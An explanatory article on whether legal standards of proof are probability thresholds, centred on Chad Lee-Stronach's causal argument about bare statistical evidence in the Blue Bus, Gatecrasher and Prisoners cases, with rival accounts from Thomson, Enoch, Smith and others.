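# Chad Lee-Stronach on statistical evidence and legal proof

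## Why a high probability may not be enough for a verdict

Courts have to decide cases on incomplete evidence, so every legal system needs a standard of proof, which is a rule about how strong the evidence must be before a judge or jury may find against someone. Legal scholars, and more recently philosophers, have argued for decades over whether a standard of proof is fundamentally a probability threshold, so that a claim counts as proved once it is likely enough to be true.

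Chad Lee-Stronach, a philosopher at Northeastern University in Boston, thinks that a high probability is enough for a verdict. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a law degree and a degree in economics, philosophy and French, both from 2011, and a 2019 doctorate from the Australian National University with a thesis titled "Morality Under Risk". In *Just probabilities* (2023), an article in the journal *Noûs*, he defends the idea that a standard of proof is a threshold of probability. Many people reject this idea because it seems to let a court hold a defendant liable on statistics alone. According to the article's abstract, Lee-Stronach argues that it does not, because working out the right probability "involves more than just statistics".

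### What the standards ask for

In civil cases, common-law courts usually apply the "preponderance of the evidence" standard, also called the "balance of probabilities". In criminal cases, the prosecution must prove guilt "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is much harder. The same evidence can therefore meet the civil standard but not the criminal one. A criminal jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995, and he later lost a civil suit over the same killings. American courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", in some civil cases with especially serious consequences, such as those about committing a person to hospital against their will.

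Legal probabilism is the view that a standard of proof is met when the probability of guilt or liability passes a threshold. This probability is a degree of belief that the evidence supports. The defendant either did it or did not, but a juror who was not there can be more or less confident about which is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes the view as a minority position among legal scholars.

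In civil cases, the view that a high enough probability justifies a verdict seems almost to restate the law. The Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for American federal juries, says that jurors must find the claim "more probably true than not true". Martin Smith, in *Civil Liability and the 50%+ Standard of Proof*, traces the figure to the equal treatment of the two parties. If neither side is to have an advantage, the party with the stronger evidence should win, and any threshold well above or below one half would favor one side. The threshold is just above 0.5 because a tie goes to the defendant.

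There is also a derivation from the costs of error. Let P be the probability of guilt on the evidence. Convicting risks punishing an innocent person, at an expected cost of (1 − P) times the harm of a false conviction. Acquitting risks freeing a guilty one, at an expected cost of P times the harm of a false acquittal. Conviction has the lower expected cost when

P ÷ (1 − P) > harm of a false conviction ÷ harm of a false acquittal.

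If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a civil dispute over money, the right-hand side is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If a false conviction is nine times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 0.9, and if it is nineteen times as bad, the threshold is 0.95.

The criminal standard has no agreed number, and one reason is that people don't agree on how much worse a false conviction is than a false acquittal. Courts have also avoided supplying a number. Buisman (2024) reports in *Definite Convictions* that the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit forbids judges and lawyers to define "beyond a reasonable doubt" to jurors. Judges who do name a figure disagree. A passage quoted in *Vargas v. Keane* (1996), an American appeals court decision, cites judges' estimates ranging from 76 to 95 percent. Lewis Ross notes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that one can defend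 the vagueness because it lets the judge or jury fit the standard to the case. Probabilists mostly use 0.9 or 0.95 as an illustration, and little in what follows depends on the choice.

### Three cases

The main trouble for legal probabilism comes from a handful of invented cases.

In the Blue Bus case, a bus runs down Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind, and nobody else sees it. Of the buses in town, 80 percent belong to the Blue Bus Company and 20 percent to the Grey Bus Company. She sues Blue Bus and offers the 80 percent figure as proof that one of its buses hit her. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe discussed the case in 1971, and it resembles a real suit, *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, which the plaintiff lost in Massachusetts in 1945.

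The probability that a blue bus hit her appears to be 0.8, far above the civil threshold. Yet most people who write about the case think she should lose. The only evidence against the company is that it owns a lot of buses.

In the **Gatecrasher** case, devised by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen in 1977, a rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can tell who paid and who climbed the fence. They sue one spectator, picked at random. The probability that he did not pay is 0.501, which is just enough if a verdict requires only a probability above 0.5. Cohen pointed out that the same argument would work against every spectator, so the organisers could collect 1,000 entrance fees even though 499 people had already paid.

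**Prisoners.** A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill a guard. The other prisoner takes no part, but no evidence shows which one he is. The state charges one of the hundred. The probability that he is guilty is 0.99, which is higher than the thresholds probabilists usually suggest for criminal cases. Convicting him still seems wrong. Here too, the same argument would support convicting all hundred prisoners, even though everyone agrees that one of them is innocent.

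The evidence in all these cases is bare (or "naked") statistical evidence, which gives only the frequency of something in a group to which the defendant belongs. Writers contrast it with individualized evidence, which concerns what this particular defendant did. The standard example is an eyewitness report. They disagree about how to distinguish the two, since a court's trust in any eyewitness also depends on how often people in such conditions get things right.

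Suppose instead that the two companies have equally large fleets, and that Mrs Brown finds a bystander who says the bus was blue. Tests show that he tells blue from grey correctly 80 percent of the time. The probability that a blue bus hit her is again 0.8, but now she will probably win if the company offers no rebuttal. A court would therefore treat the two bodies of evidence in opposite ways, even though they support the same probability.

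Mock jurors also distinguish statistical evidence from evidence about the particular case, even when both make liability equally probable. In a 1992 study, the psychologist Gary Wells told some subjects about the company's 80 percent share of traffic. He told others that an attendant, whose log-book entries were right 80 percent of the time, had recorded a blue bus. Both groups put the probability at about 80 percent, but only 8.2 percent of the first group found against the company, compared with 67.1 percent of the second. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, examined this finding as the "Wells effect". It doesn't settle whether people are right to make the distinction.

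Raising the threshold would not remove the difficulty. Smith imagines that 95 percent of the buses are blue. The reluctance to find against the company remains, yet a single eyewitness's testimony would still be enough, even though it might well be less than 95 percent reliable. If less reliable testimony is enough for a verdict when the statistic is not, no threshold can give the right result in both cases.

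### Three claims that conflict

The puzzle, which philosophers call the proof paradox, comes down to three claims:

1. A standard of proof is met whenever the probability of guilt or liability, given the evidence, passes the threshold.
2. In Blue Bus, Gatecrasher and Prisoners, the evidence puts that probability above the threshold.
3. In those cases the standard of proof is not met.

Any two of them rule out the other one, so something has to go.

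Some writers give up claim 3 and accept the verdicts. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), an article in the Florida State University Law Review, argues that statistical evidence should be sufficient by itself in both criminal and civil trials. Defenders of this view can point out that eyewitnesses are often mistaken, and argue that courts would make fewer errors overall if they stopped discounting good statistics. But they must also accept the thousand entrance fees in Cohen's example. There is a milder way to give up the claim. Ross observes in *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox* that a court could exclude bare statistics, or declare them legally insufficient, before anyone weighs them against the standard of proof. The verdict would then be improper for a reason unrelated to probability. This approach is compatible with probabilism, but it doesn't explain why the law should have such a rule.

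More of the recent philosophical work rejects claim 1. On these views, a verdict needs more than a high probability. For instance, it must amount to knowledge, or rest on the kind of evidence that tracks the truth. Georgi Gardiner, in *The Reasonable and the Relevant*, drops numerical thresholds and asks whether the evidence rules out every relevant way the accusation could be false.

Lee-Stronach is among those who reject claim 2. If statistics alone do not settle the probability of liability, then Mrs Brown's 80 percent figure may not establish a 0.8 probability that Blue Bus is liable, and the threshold can stay the same.

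An example from *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference*, an unsigned working draft, makes this more plausible. Someone has scribbled in a library book, and the only suspects are Annie, who owns 80 pens, and Bob, who owns 20. Nobody would conclude that Annie is 80 percent likely to be the culprit. The scribbler first decided to scribble and then reached for a pen, so the number of pens has no bearing on who it was. The draft argues that the number of buses may be equally irrelevant if the accident came from some failing in how one of the companies was run. The figure of 0.8 depends on an unstated assumption that each bus in town was equally likely to be the one that crashed.

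The draft does not extend this to Prisoners, where it accepts that the probability of guilt is as high as it looks and that the evidence still falls short of proof. Prisoners is therefore the harder test for anyone who gives up claim 2, including Lee-Stronach. An older proposal that also gives up claim 2 has a similar gap. In 1979 the legal scholar David Kaye suggested that a plaintiff who offers only a statistic gives the court reason to lower the probability, since better evidence ought to exist. That is plausible for Mrs Brown, who might have looked harder. But in Prisoners, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the lack of other evidence is stipulated and is nobody's fault.

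### Probabilities and causes

Whether claim 2 is true depends on how one gets from evidence to a probability.

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that A and B are both true divided by the probability that B is true. It can differ from P(B | A). If a fair die has landed on an even number, the probability that it shows a two is one third, but if it shows a two, the probability that the number is even is 1. People in court easily confuse the two. For example, if 5 percent of unrelated people would match a bloodstain by coincidence, a defendant who matches is not necessarily 95 percent likely to have left it. If there was only a 1 percent chance before the match that the blood was his, the match would raise it to about 17 percent.

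Bayes' theorem gives the rule for such updating. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 0.8 becomes odds of 4 to 1:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence.

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Mrs Brown's bystander says "blue" 80 percent of the time when the bus is blue and 20 percent of the time when it is grey, so his testimony has a likelihood ratio of 4. With equal fleets, the odds that the bus was blue start at 1 to 1 and end at 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8, as in the earlier comparison. If Blue Bus instead has 80 percent of the buses and the odds start at 4 to 1 for that reason, the same testimony raises them to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

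In this calculation, the fleet share and the witness's testimony each contribute a factor of 4, but the fleet share sets the starting odds and the testimony changes them. Some probabilists have concluded that bare statistics have a likelihood ratio of 1, and so no value as evidence, because a plaintiff could produce the same figures whatever the defendant had done. Others, including the legal scholar Christian Dahlman, calculate a ratio well above 1 on assumptions they regard as plausible.

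The starting odds depend on what one believes about how the accident happened. *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference* describes a version in which Blue Bus has 80 buses and a rival company has 20. Exactly one of the companies has a reckless policy that gives each of its buses a 5 percent chance of crashing, and exactly one bus has crashed. Before the crash there was no reason to suspect either company more than the other, so the odds start at 1 to 1. If Blue Bus has the policy, the probability of exactly one crash among its 80 buses is about 0.07, since one would expect four. If the smaller company has it, the probability is about 0.38. The likelihood ratio is less than one fifth, and the probability that Blue Bus is responsible is 0.16, even though the fleets are the same size as before.

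A causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others, makes assumptions of this kind explicit. For the bystander, one arrow would run from the colour of the bus to what he saw, and another from what he saw to what he told the court. An arrow would also run from the fleet sizes to the colour of the bus that hit Mrs Brown, with none running back. Lee-Stronach's argument combines formal methods for reasoning about causes with a causal account of legal evidence that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson published in 1986.

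Such graphs also help to expose confounders, which are variables that affect two others and so make them correlate, even if neither affects the other. For example, people buy more ice cream and swim more in hot weather, so drownings go up in the weeks when ice cream sells well. Someone who knew only the sales figures could predict the drownings fairly well, but closing the ice cream stands would not prevent them.

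## How Lee-Stronach gets from evidence to a probability

Lee-Stronach takes the causal part of his argument from the MIT philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Thomson tried to work out what people feel is missing when a plaintiff's only evidence is the defendant's market share.

### What Thomson asks of evidence

Thomson's main example closely resembles Blue Bus. A taxi weaves across the road at night, and Mrs Smith swerves to avoid it, hits a parked car and breaks both legs. She could see that it was a taxi but not what colour it was. Red Cab ran six of the ten taxis in town that night, and Green Cab ran the other four. Thomson accepts that the probability that a Red Cab taxi caused the accident is 0.6. She even thinks rationality requires this degree of belief, because nobody knows anything else that bears on whose taxi it was. She is puzzled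 that most people would still be uncomfortable making Red Cab pay.

She suspects that they want evidence with the right kind of causal connection to the disputed fact. If a witness says the taxi looked red to him, the taxi's being red would explain why it looked that way, so this evidence points back to its cause. Evidence can also point forward to an effect. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, that would help to explain why one of its taxis caused an accident. Or the evidence and the accident may share a cause. If a red taxi hit a parked car four blocks further on, and its driver was obviously drunk, his drunkenness would explain both accidents.

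The market share has none of these connections. Nothing the court knows about the accident happened because the taxi was red. Mrs Smith's testimony, by contrast, is individualized evidence that the vehicle was a taxi, because a taxi's coming at her would explain her belief that one did. It is not individualized evidence that the vehicle was a red taxi, because the colour had nothing to do with its looking like a taxi to her. The court would have individualized evidence against Red Cab only if it had a fact that a distinguishing feature of Red Cab's taxis helped to bring about, or a fact that helps to explain why one of them caused the accident.

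Thomson accepts some statistics as individualized evidence. If an employer's workforce has a very different racial make-up from the local population, a rejected applicant can offer the figures as evidence of discrimination. Thomson counts these figures as individualized because an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection.

Thomson thinks the causal connection matters because without it a true verdict is just luck. It need not make the claim more probable, and she grants that an eyewitness can be less reliable than a good statistic. She illustrates this with a lottery. Bert holds five of the hundred tickets, so Alfred concludes that Bert will lose, and Bert does lose. Alfred had a 95 percent chance of being right, but he didn't know that Bert would lose. Alice, however, has learned that the ticket seller tore up Bertha's stub before the draw. The missing stub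 causes Bertha to lose, and in Thomson's terms it "guarantees" that she will. A jury that finds against Red Cab on the market share is in Alfred's position, since it would be right only by luck. Thomson sympathises with people who think it unjust to impose liability on that basis.

Thomson keeps the familiar standards of proof but asks jurors to apply them to a stronger claim than "the defendant did it". In a civil case, jurors must think it more probable than not that the facts before them guarantee the defendant's liability, and in a criminal case they must be sure of this beyond a reasonable doubt.

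The guarantee is the weakest part of Thomson's account. In *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, Gardiner imagines a witness who thinks the attacker wore sandals but can't remember the incident well. The sandals may have caused the memory, but a memory like that guarantees very little. Perhaps Thomson means only that a crime must have taken place to have caused the evidence. That is true, but it doesn't help jurors, who would have to know that the crime took place before they could know what it caused.

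### From a causal link to a number

Lee-Stronach keeps the probability threshold but uses the causal link differently from Thomson. Thomson grants that the probability is 0.6 and says that a verdict needs something more. Lee-Stronach brings in causes earlier, when the court works out the probability. Thomson did consider a doubt about the probability in a footnote. Some readers had told her that there might have been more green taxis than red ones in that part of town. She thought this a mistake, and invited anyone who disagreed to suppose that Red Cab admits the proportions there were the same as in the town as a whole. But that admission would settle only how many taxis of each colour were about, not how dangerously each company's drivers drove.

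The abstract of *Just probabilities* gives the argument only in outline, so the Blue Bus calculation that follows is an illustration of the idea and not Lee-Stronach's own. Say that the town has 80 blue buses and 20 grey ones, so that the odds are 80 to 20 if every bus is equally likely to run someone down. Now suppose that the grey buses have bad brakes, and that each is five times as likely as a blue one to cause such an accident. The odds become 80 to 100 (20 buses times 5), and the probability is 44 percent. Mrs Brown now loses. If a grey bus is *r* times as likely as a blue one to cause the accident, then

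probability that the bus was blue = 80 ÷ (80 + 20*r*) = 4 ÷ (4 + *r*).

This is above one half only if *r* is less than 4.

As before, the bystander's testimony of "blue" multiplies the odds by 4. Even with the bad brakes, the odds rise from 80:100 to 320:100, a probability of 76 percent, so Mrs Brown wins.

When the fleet share is the only evidence, the causal graph has two arrows running into the colour of the bus that hit her, one from the sizes of the fleets and one from how dangerous each company's buses are. No arrow runs from the colour to anything the court has observed. The bystander's testimony adds a route from the colour to something the court has observed, so the court can reason back from the testimony to the colour.

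The graph also shows when multiplying by 4 is legitimate. Formal causal inference usually assumes that once the values of a variable's direct causes are fixed, the variable is independent of everything except its own effects. Gebharter and Sikorski (2026) present this as the causal Markov condition in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*. In this graph, the bystander's testimony therefore doesn't depend on the fleets once the colour of the bus is given. If he had said "blue" partly because he knew that most buses in town are blue, the graph would need another arrow from the fleets to his testimony, and multiplying by 4 would count the fleet share twice.

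Statisticians had made the point about accident risk well before Lee-Stronach. Mengersen, Moynihan and Tweedie (2007), in *Causality and Association*, discuss a town with three blue taxis and one yellow one. They say the 75 percent figure for blue requires that each taxi is equally likely to be driven negligently and equally likely to hit the injured person. Without those assumptions, the argument uses "the wrong set of probabilities", because it gives the chance that a randomly chosen taxi is blue, not the chance that a blue taxi caused the injury. *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015) also concludes that the standard Blue Bus story contains too little information for a Bayesian inference.

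### What a court may assume when it doesn't know

A probabilist could answer that a court with no information about the companies' driving should treat them alike. Suppose the court knows that one company's buses are each five times as dangerous as the other's, but doesn't know which company that is. If it is Grey Bus, the weights for blue and grey are 80 and 100. If it is Blue Bus, they are 400 and 20. The totals are 480 for blue and 120 for grey, so the probability that the bus was blue is again 80 percent. This works when accidents are rare. In the earlier example of the reckless policy, a large reckless fleet would probably have had more than one crash, so a single crash was evidence for the small one. Thomson insisted on 0.6 for much the same reason that a probabilist would give for 80 percent here.

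So Lee-Stronach needs a reason why a court may not fill the gap in its knowledge with an even-handed guess. One possible reason is that the court should use a range of probabilities instead. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2016), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, argue that even very strong assumptions leave some uncertainty about the "probability of causation", which they express as an upper and a lower bound. If the court knows only that neither company's buses are more than five times as dangerous as the other's, the fleet share puts the probability between 44 and 95 percent, so Mrs Brown has not shown that it is above one half.

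Unfortunately, this also threatens the eyewitness case that courts would accept.

| Evidence that the bus was blue | Grey buses five times as dangerous | Equal danger | Blue buses five times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent of the fleet | 44% | 80% | 95% |
| Equal fleets and the bystander | 44% | 80% | 95% |
| 80 percent of the fleet and the bystander | 76% | 94% | 99% |

The first two rows are identical, so if doubt about accident rates defeats the fleet share, it should also defeat the bystander's testimony when the fleets are equal. Almost nobody thinks it does. To distinguish the two cases, the court could start both companies at even odds as a matter of fairness and let only trace evidence, which the disputed event itself produced, change those odds. The bystander's testimony is trace evidence, but the fleet share is not. The starting odds would then be a rule about how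 to treat the parties rather than a measure of how likely each company was to cause an accident, and a critic could fairly ask whether the result is still a probability of liability.

Steele and Colyvan (2023), in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, defend probabilism without needing to separate the two bus cases. They think bare statistics are troubling because the statistics depend on a single model that may not fit the case. Perhaps blue buses don't run on that street at that hour, which a timetable would show, or perhaps some companies have more accidents than others. They think similar doubts can arise about a DNA match, since a laboratory may contaminate a sample, and to some degree about all evidence, so the difference between a market share and an eyewitness would be one of degree. They also suspect that people react differently to the two bus cases partly because of how the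 stories are told, since a witness who says "blue" makes the blue buses more prominent in the listener's mind.

### Objections to the causal link

The graph shows a difficulty with Thomson's test. A company that owns more buses tends to cause more accidents, so an arrow does run from the fleets to the colour of the bus. The legal scholar Mike Redmayne objected in 2008 that even bare statistics can have the kind of causal relationship Thomson describes, which would make her test useless. *Proof Paradoxes*, an article on their disagreement, concedes that her notion of causation is too vague but argues that a more exact one can save the test. Its main reply to Redmayne is that ownership figures alone don't justify a conclusion about accident rates. This fits Lee-Stronach's argument, which also depends on the step from ownership to accidents requiring separate evidence.

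Prisoners seems to contain an even closer causal connection. If Jones was one of the 99 prisoners out of a hundred who joined the attack, the evidence would have been that only 98 took part had he stood aside. The statistic therefore depends on what he did, much as a fingerprint would. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, raises this objection against Thomson and credits it to Gardiner, Martin Smith and the philosopher Marcello Di Bello.

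The best reply is that the count depends on each of the hundred prisoners' acts in the same way, so it doesn't single out Jones. Thomson requires that something distinguishing the defendant from the other candidates play a causal role, and there is no such thing here.

That rescues Thomson, but Lee-Stronach needs a reason to doubt the 0.99 probability, and one is very hard to find in this case. Suppose each prisoner independently had the same probability *q* of joining in. Before the count, the odds that Jones did so are *q* ÷ (1 − *q*). If he did, exactly 98 of the other 99 must have joined him, which has probability 99*q*⁹⁸(1 − *q*). If he did not, all 99 others took part, which has probability *q*⁹⁹. The likelihood ratio is 99(1 − *q*) ÷ *q*. Multiplying it by the starting odds cancels *q* and leaves 99 to 1, however violent or peaceful the prisoners were. Jones may have been less inclined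 to attack than the others, but his odds of joining in would have to be less than about a fifth of theirs to bring the probability of guilt below 0.95. And if the state picked him at random and knows nothing else about him, the probability is 0.99 even if some prisoners were more inclined to attack than others.

Blome-Tillmann, in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, offers a counterexample to the view that evidence is individualized whenever the defendant's act caused it. Hannah is the first person to climb the fence at a rodeo. Others see her and follow, until 700 of the 1,000 people inside have not paid. The organisers know nothing of this and pick her at random to sue. Her gatecrashing caused the 70 percent figure, so on this view the figure is individualized and the court should hold her liable, but almost everyone thinks it should not.

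Here the formal version of the causal approach does better than Thomson's. A court has to build its graph from what it has reason to believe, and it has no reason to believe that the rush began with Hannah. If it knew that, it would already know she had climbed the fence.

In another of Blome-Tillmann's cases, Sarah is walking to the pub, sees a crowd climbing into a stadium and decides to join in. The others' gatecrashing is now a cause of hers. Blome-Tillmann thought this case posed no problem for Thomson, but Gardiner points out that Thomson also accepts evidence of what caused the act. Gardiner replies on Thomson's behalf that the crowd caused Sarah's act by giving her an opportunity, whereas the 70 percent figure counts against her only because it is a large share. To use the causal connection, the court would have to know that Sarah noticed the crowd, and knowing this would give it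 evidence about Sarah herself.

Blome-Tillmann also argues that a causal account makes blameless mistakes impossible. An innocent defendant has no guilt that could have caused the evidence, so there could never be individualized evidence against him, and a court that convicted him could not have met the standard of proof. But courts sometimes convict innocent people on strong, misleading evidence without doing anything wrong. Thomson can answer that jurors need only be sure enough that they have a guarantee, and they can be sure but mistaken. A probabilist can answer more easily, because the likelihood ratio already allows for the one grey bus in five that the bystander calls "blue".

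The objection most relevant to Lee-Stronach concerns motive. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, cite him when they describe trace evidence as causally downstream of the crime. They argue that pointing forward to a crime, instead of back from one, does not make a bare prediction unfit for a trial. A motive also comes before the crime and makes it more likely, and courts rightly accept evidence of it. They conclude that evidence should be judged by whether it concerns this particular crime, not by which side of the crime it lies on.

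Causal graphs can accommodate motive. Gebharter and Sikorski draw it as a cause of guilt, with an arrow into the act, so it can raise the probability of guilt. Thomson's drunken party works the same way. The objection would succeed only against someone who counted only trace evidence. A more moderate rule would count motive but still require some trace evidence for a verdict. That seems close to what courts do, since few people would want to convict someone of murder just because he had a strong reason to want the victim dead.

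### When the assumptions hold and the number is high

A probabilist still has to decide what to do when the causal assumptions are well supported and the probability remains above the threshold. Mengersen and colleagues imagine that a year of records shows blue taxis negligently hitting three times as many people as the yellow taxi. The court would still have to check that the same drivers and mechanics were at work, and that blue taxis had a licence for the area. Mengersen and colleagues think the court might refuse to find against the blue company even then. But if every check favoured the plaintiff, doubts about causes could no longer bring the probability below one half.

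Thomson has a criminal case of the same kind. Tice and Simonson, acting separately, both shoot at Summers. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills Summers. If we also assume that tests show the two guns and the two men's aim to be equally good, the probability that Tice fired the fatal pellet is 0.95, and the causal model behind that figure is about as well supported as a court could expect. Thomson thinks it would be wrong to convict Tice of murder on this evidence, though he is plainly guilty of attempted murder.

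If a standard of proof is just a probability threshold, and 0.95 is above it, the court should convict him. The same goes for Jones at 0.99. Steele and Colyvan find this less shocking than most writers do. They suggest that convicting one man in Prisoners may seem wrong because it is unfair when the evidence against all hundred is the same, and they have no strong intuition against finding all of them guilty. A court that did so would knowingly convict one innocent man, but it should also expect one wrongful conviction if it convicted a hundred unconnected defendants at 0.99 each.

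A probabilist who wants to acquit Jones and Tice could require trace evidence that points specifically to the defendant. But making this a separate condition on verdicts means conceding, with Thomson, that a high probability is not enough. Lee-Stronach holds that standards of proof reduce to probabilities, so he would have to show that without such evidence the court lacks the right kind of probability. That is plausible for Mrs Brown's bus, but much less so for a prisoner whom the state picked at random from a hundred, knowing that 99 of them are guilty.

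## Rival explanations of what bare statistics lack

Most of Lee-Stronach's rivals accept that the probability of guilt or liability in Blue Bus and Prisoners is as high as it looks. They think a verdict needs something a high probability does not provide, but disagree about what it is.

### Sensitivity and deterrence

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, start from a lottery, as Thomson did. Ann, whose ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, hasn't seen the result of the draw, so most people would say she doesn't know that she lost. Beth's ticket had a better chance, but she has read the winning numbers in the newspaper and hers are not there. Newspapers sometimes make mistakes, so the probability that Beth won is also one in a million. Most people would say that Beth does know she lost.

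A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Beth's belief that she lost is sensitive because, if she had won, she would almost certainly have learned so from the newspaper. Ann would still believe that she had lost even if she had won, so her belief is not sensitive. Philosophers dispute whether knowledge always requires sensitivity. Enoch and colleagues claim only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, other things being equal.

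A court that finds against Blue Bus because of its market share is in Ann's position. If a grey bus had hit Mrs Brown, the company would still have owned 80 percent of the buses and the court would still have found against it, but an eyewitness would probably have said that the bus was grey. In Prisoners, a court that relied on the count would have convicted Jones even if he had stood aside.

Enoch and colleagues nevertheless deny that courts should value knowledge or sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers which of two criminal justice systems they would choose for their own children. System A convicts only when the court has knowledge, or something like it. System B sometimes convicts without it, but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing System A would be "knowledge fetishism", since a court that rejects good statistical evidence will make more mistakes.

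Their legal objection to bare statistics is that relying on them weakens the incentive to obey the law. They adapt the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's argument about evidence of a defendant's character. John is outside a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket or climb the fence, and 98 percent of the crowd will get in without paying. If courts convict on that figure, they will punish him even if he buys a ticket, so he might as well climb. If most of the crowd pays, courts that rely on the statistics won't convict him even if he climbs.

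The law deters John through the difference his choice makes:

extra expected penalty for climbing = penalty × (chance of conviction if he climbs − chance of conviction if he pays).

With bare statistics the two chances are almost equal, so the difference is close to zero. If the court relies on an attendant who is right 80 percent of the time, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2, or 60 percent of the penalty. The attendant's report is also sensitive for the same reason, since John can think beforehand "if I pay, they won't punish me" and the court can say at his trial that it would not have convicted him if he had paid. In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, Enoch and his co-authors repeat that only the argument about incentives supports conclusions about the law of evidence.

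A legal probabilist could accept this argument. The standard of proof would still be a probability threshold, and courts would exclude bare statistics to protect deterrence. This would also help with the case of Jones, whose 0.99 probability of guilt is hard for a causal account to challenge. A prisoner who expects almost everyone else to attack has less reason to hold back if the court will convict him whether or not he joins in.

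But the incentive argument doesn't cover all the troubling cases. In Thomson's shooting example, Tice fired 95 of the 100 pellets. He could choose whether to shoot, but not whose pellet would kill Summers. Convicting him of murder would not weaken his reason not to shoot, because there would have been no case against him if he hadn't. The conviction would still be insensitive, since the evidence would have been the same if one of Simonson's pellets had killed Summers.

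The Blue Bus case is also awkward for the incentive argument made by Enoch and colleagues. When a blue bus avoids an accident, there is usually no accident to sue over. Sridharan (2025), in *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts*, notes that a verdict based on market share counts as insensitive only if one assumes that another bus would have hit the plaintiff instead. If Blue Bus had to pay for every unexplained accident in town, it would still gain by driving carefully, while Grey Bus would have less reason to take care. Enoch and colleagues acknowledge that a company's incentives are more complicated than John's, and say that courts should not discount a statistic when incentives give no reason to distrust it. They also concede that their argument seems to count against evidence of motive, which courts readily accept.

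Chiao doubts that the effect on deterrence is usually large. Few people know how courts treat statistics, and many would refrain from assault whatever the courts did, because they think it is wrong.

Sensitivity has its own difficulties. In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, Smith describes a witness who truthfully reports a blue bus but has a grudge against the company and would have blamed it anyway. Her testimony is insensitive, but a court that doesn't know about the grudge does no wrong by relying on it. In Smith's other example, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and only one of them has paid. The police catch Joe with a television and have no other evidence against him. Suppose he is a thief who joined in only because he saw the looting. If he had not stolen a television, he would have gone home without one, so the evidence against him is sensitive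 but still too weak to convict him. If Joe is instead the one who paid, the same evidence is insensitive. The court would therefore have to decide whether he is guilty before it could tell whether its evidence was sensitive.

A likelihood ratio avoids this problem because the court can estimate it without knowing what happened. The possibility of a grudge makes "blue" more likely when the bus was grey, which lowers the ratio. Sensitivity, by contrast, depends on what would have happened in the particular case, including facts the court has not been told.

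### Tracking the truth over many cases

Chiao replies to Enoch and colleagues that a method can track the truth over many cases even if it would fail in the one case they imagine. He borrows his measures from medical testing, which uses "sensitivity" in a different sense. A medical test's sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom it identifies, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears.

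Chiao applies a test with 90 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity to 1,000 people. If 100 of them have the condition, the test correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 180 of the other 900, so only 33 percent of positive results are correct. If 300 have the condition, it correctly flags 270 and wrongly flags 140, so about 66 percent are correct. The percentages differ only because the condition is more common in the second case. Bayes' theorem gives the same answers, since the likelihood ratio stays at 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 while the starting odds rise from 1:9 to 3:7.

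In Prisoners, convicting everyone would produce one mistaken verdict and acquitting everyone would produce 99, so convicting everyone does less harm even if a false conviction is nineteen times as bad as a false acquittal. Yet convicting everyone in the yard has zero specificity among the prisoners, because it clears nobody. Chiao answers that the rule's specificity depends on who the initial suspects were. If they also included 9,900 people in the nearby town, the rule would clear all but one of the 9,901 innocent people. But he admits that a rule doesn't become acceptable by clearing people nobody seriously suspected, and in Prisoners everyone already knows that the attackers were in the yard.

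Chiao and a causal probabilist both judge evidence by probabilities, but the causal probabilist also asks whether a group's base rate is the right starting point for an individual defendant.

### What would need explaining

Smith thinks a court should find against a defendant only if the evidence as a whole gives normic support to the claim against them. Evidence gives a claim normic support if we would need an explanation for the claim being false despite the evidence. If an eyewitness swears that she saw Joe steal and he is innocent, there must be some explanation. Perhaps she lied or mistook him for someone else. But when the evidence is only statistical and Joe turns out to be the customer who paid, nothing needs explaining, since somebody had to be. A fleet share does not provide normic support, and neither does the count of attackers in Prisoners.

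Courts could require normic support as well as a probability threshold. Smith sees a reason to keep the threshold, because even evidence that gives a claim normic support can leave it fairly improbable. For example, many things might have distorted what a witness saw, and each would explain the error if she was wrong.

Smith uses the idea to reinterpret *Kaminsky v. Hertz*, a 1980 Michigan case. A court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, after hearing that Hertz owned 90 percent of such trucks. Lawyers sometimes cite this as a verdict based on bare statistics. Smith disagrees, because a truck with a Hertz logo that did not belong to Hertz would need explaining. A causal graph supports his reading, since a company's ownership of a truck normally causes the truck to carry its logo.

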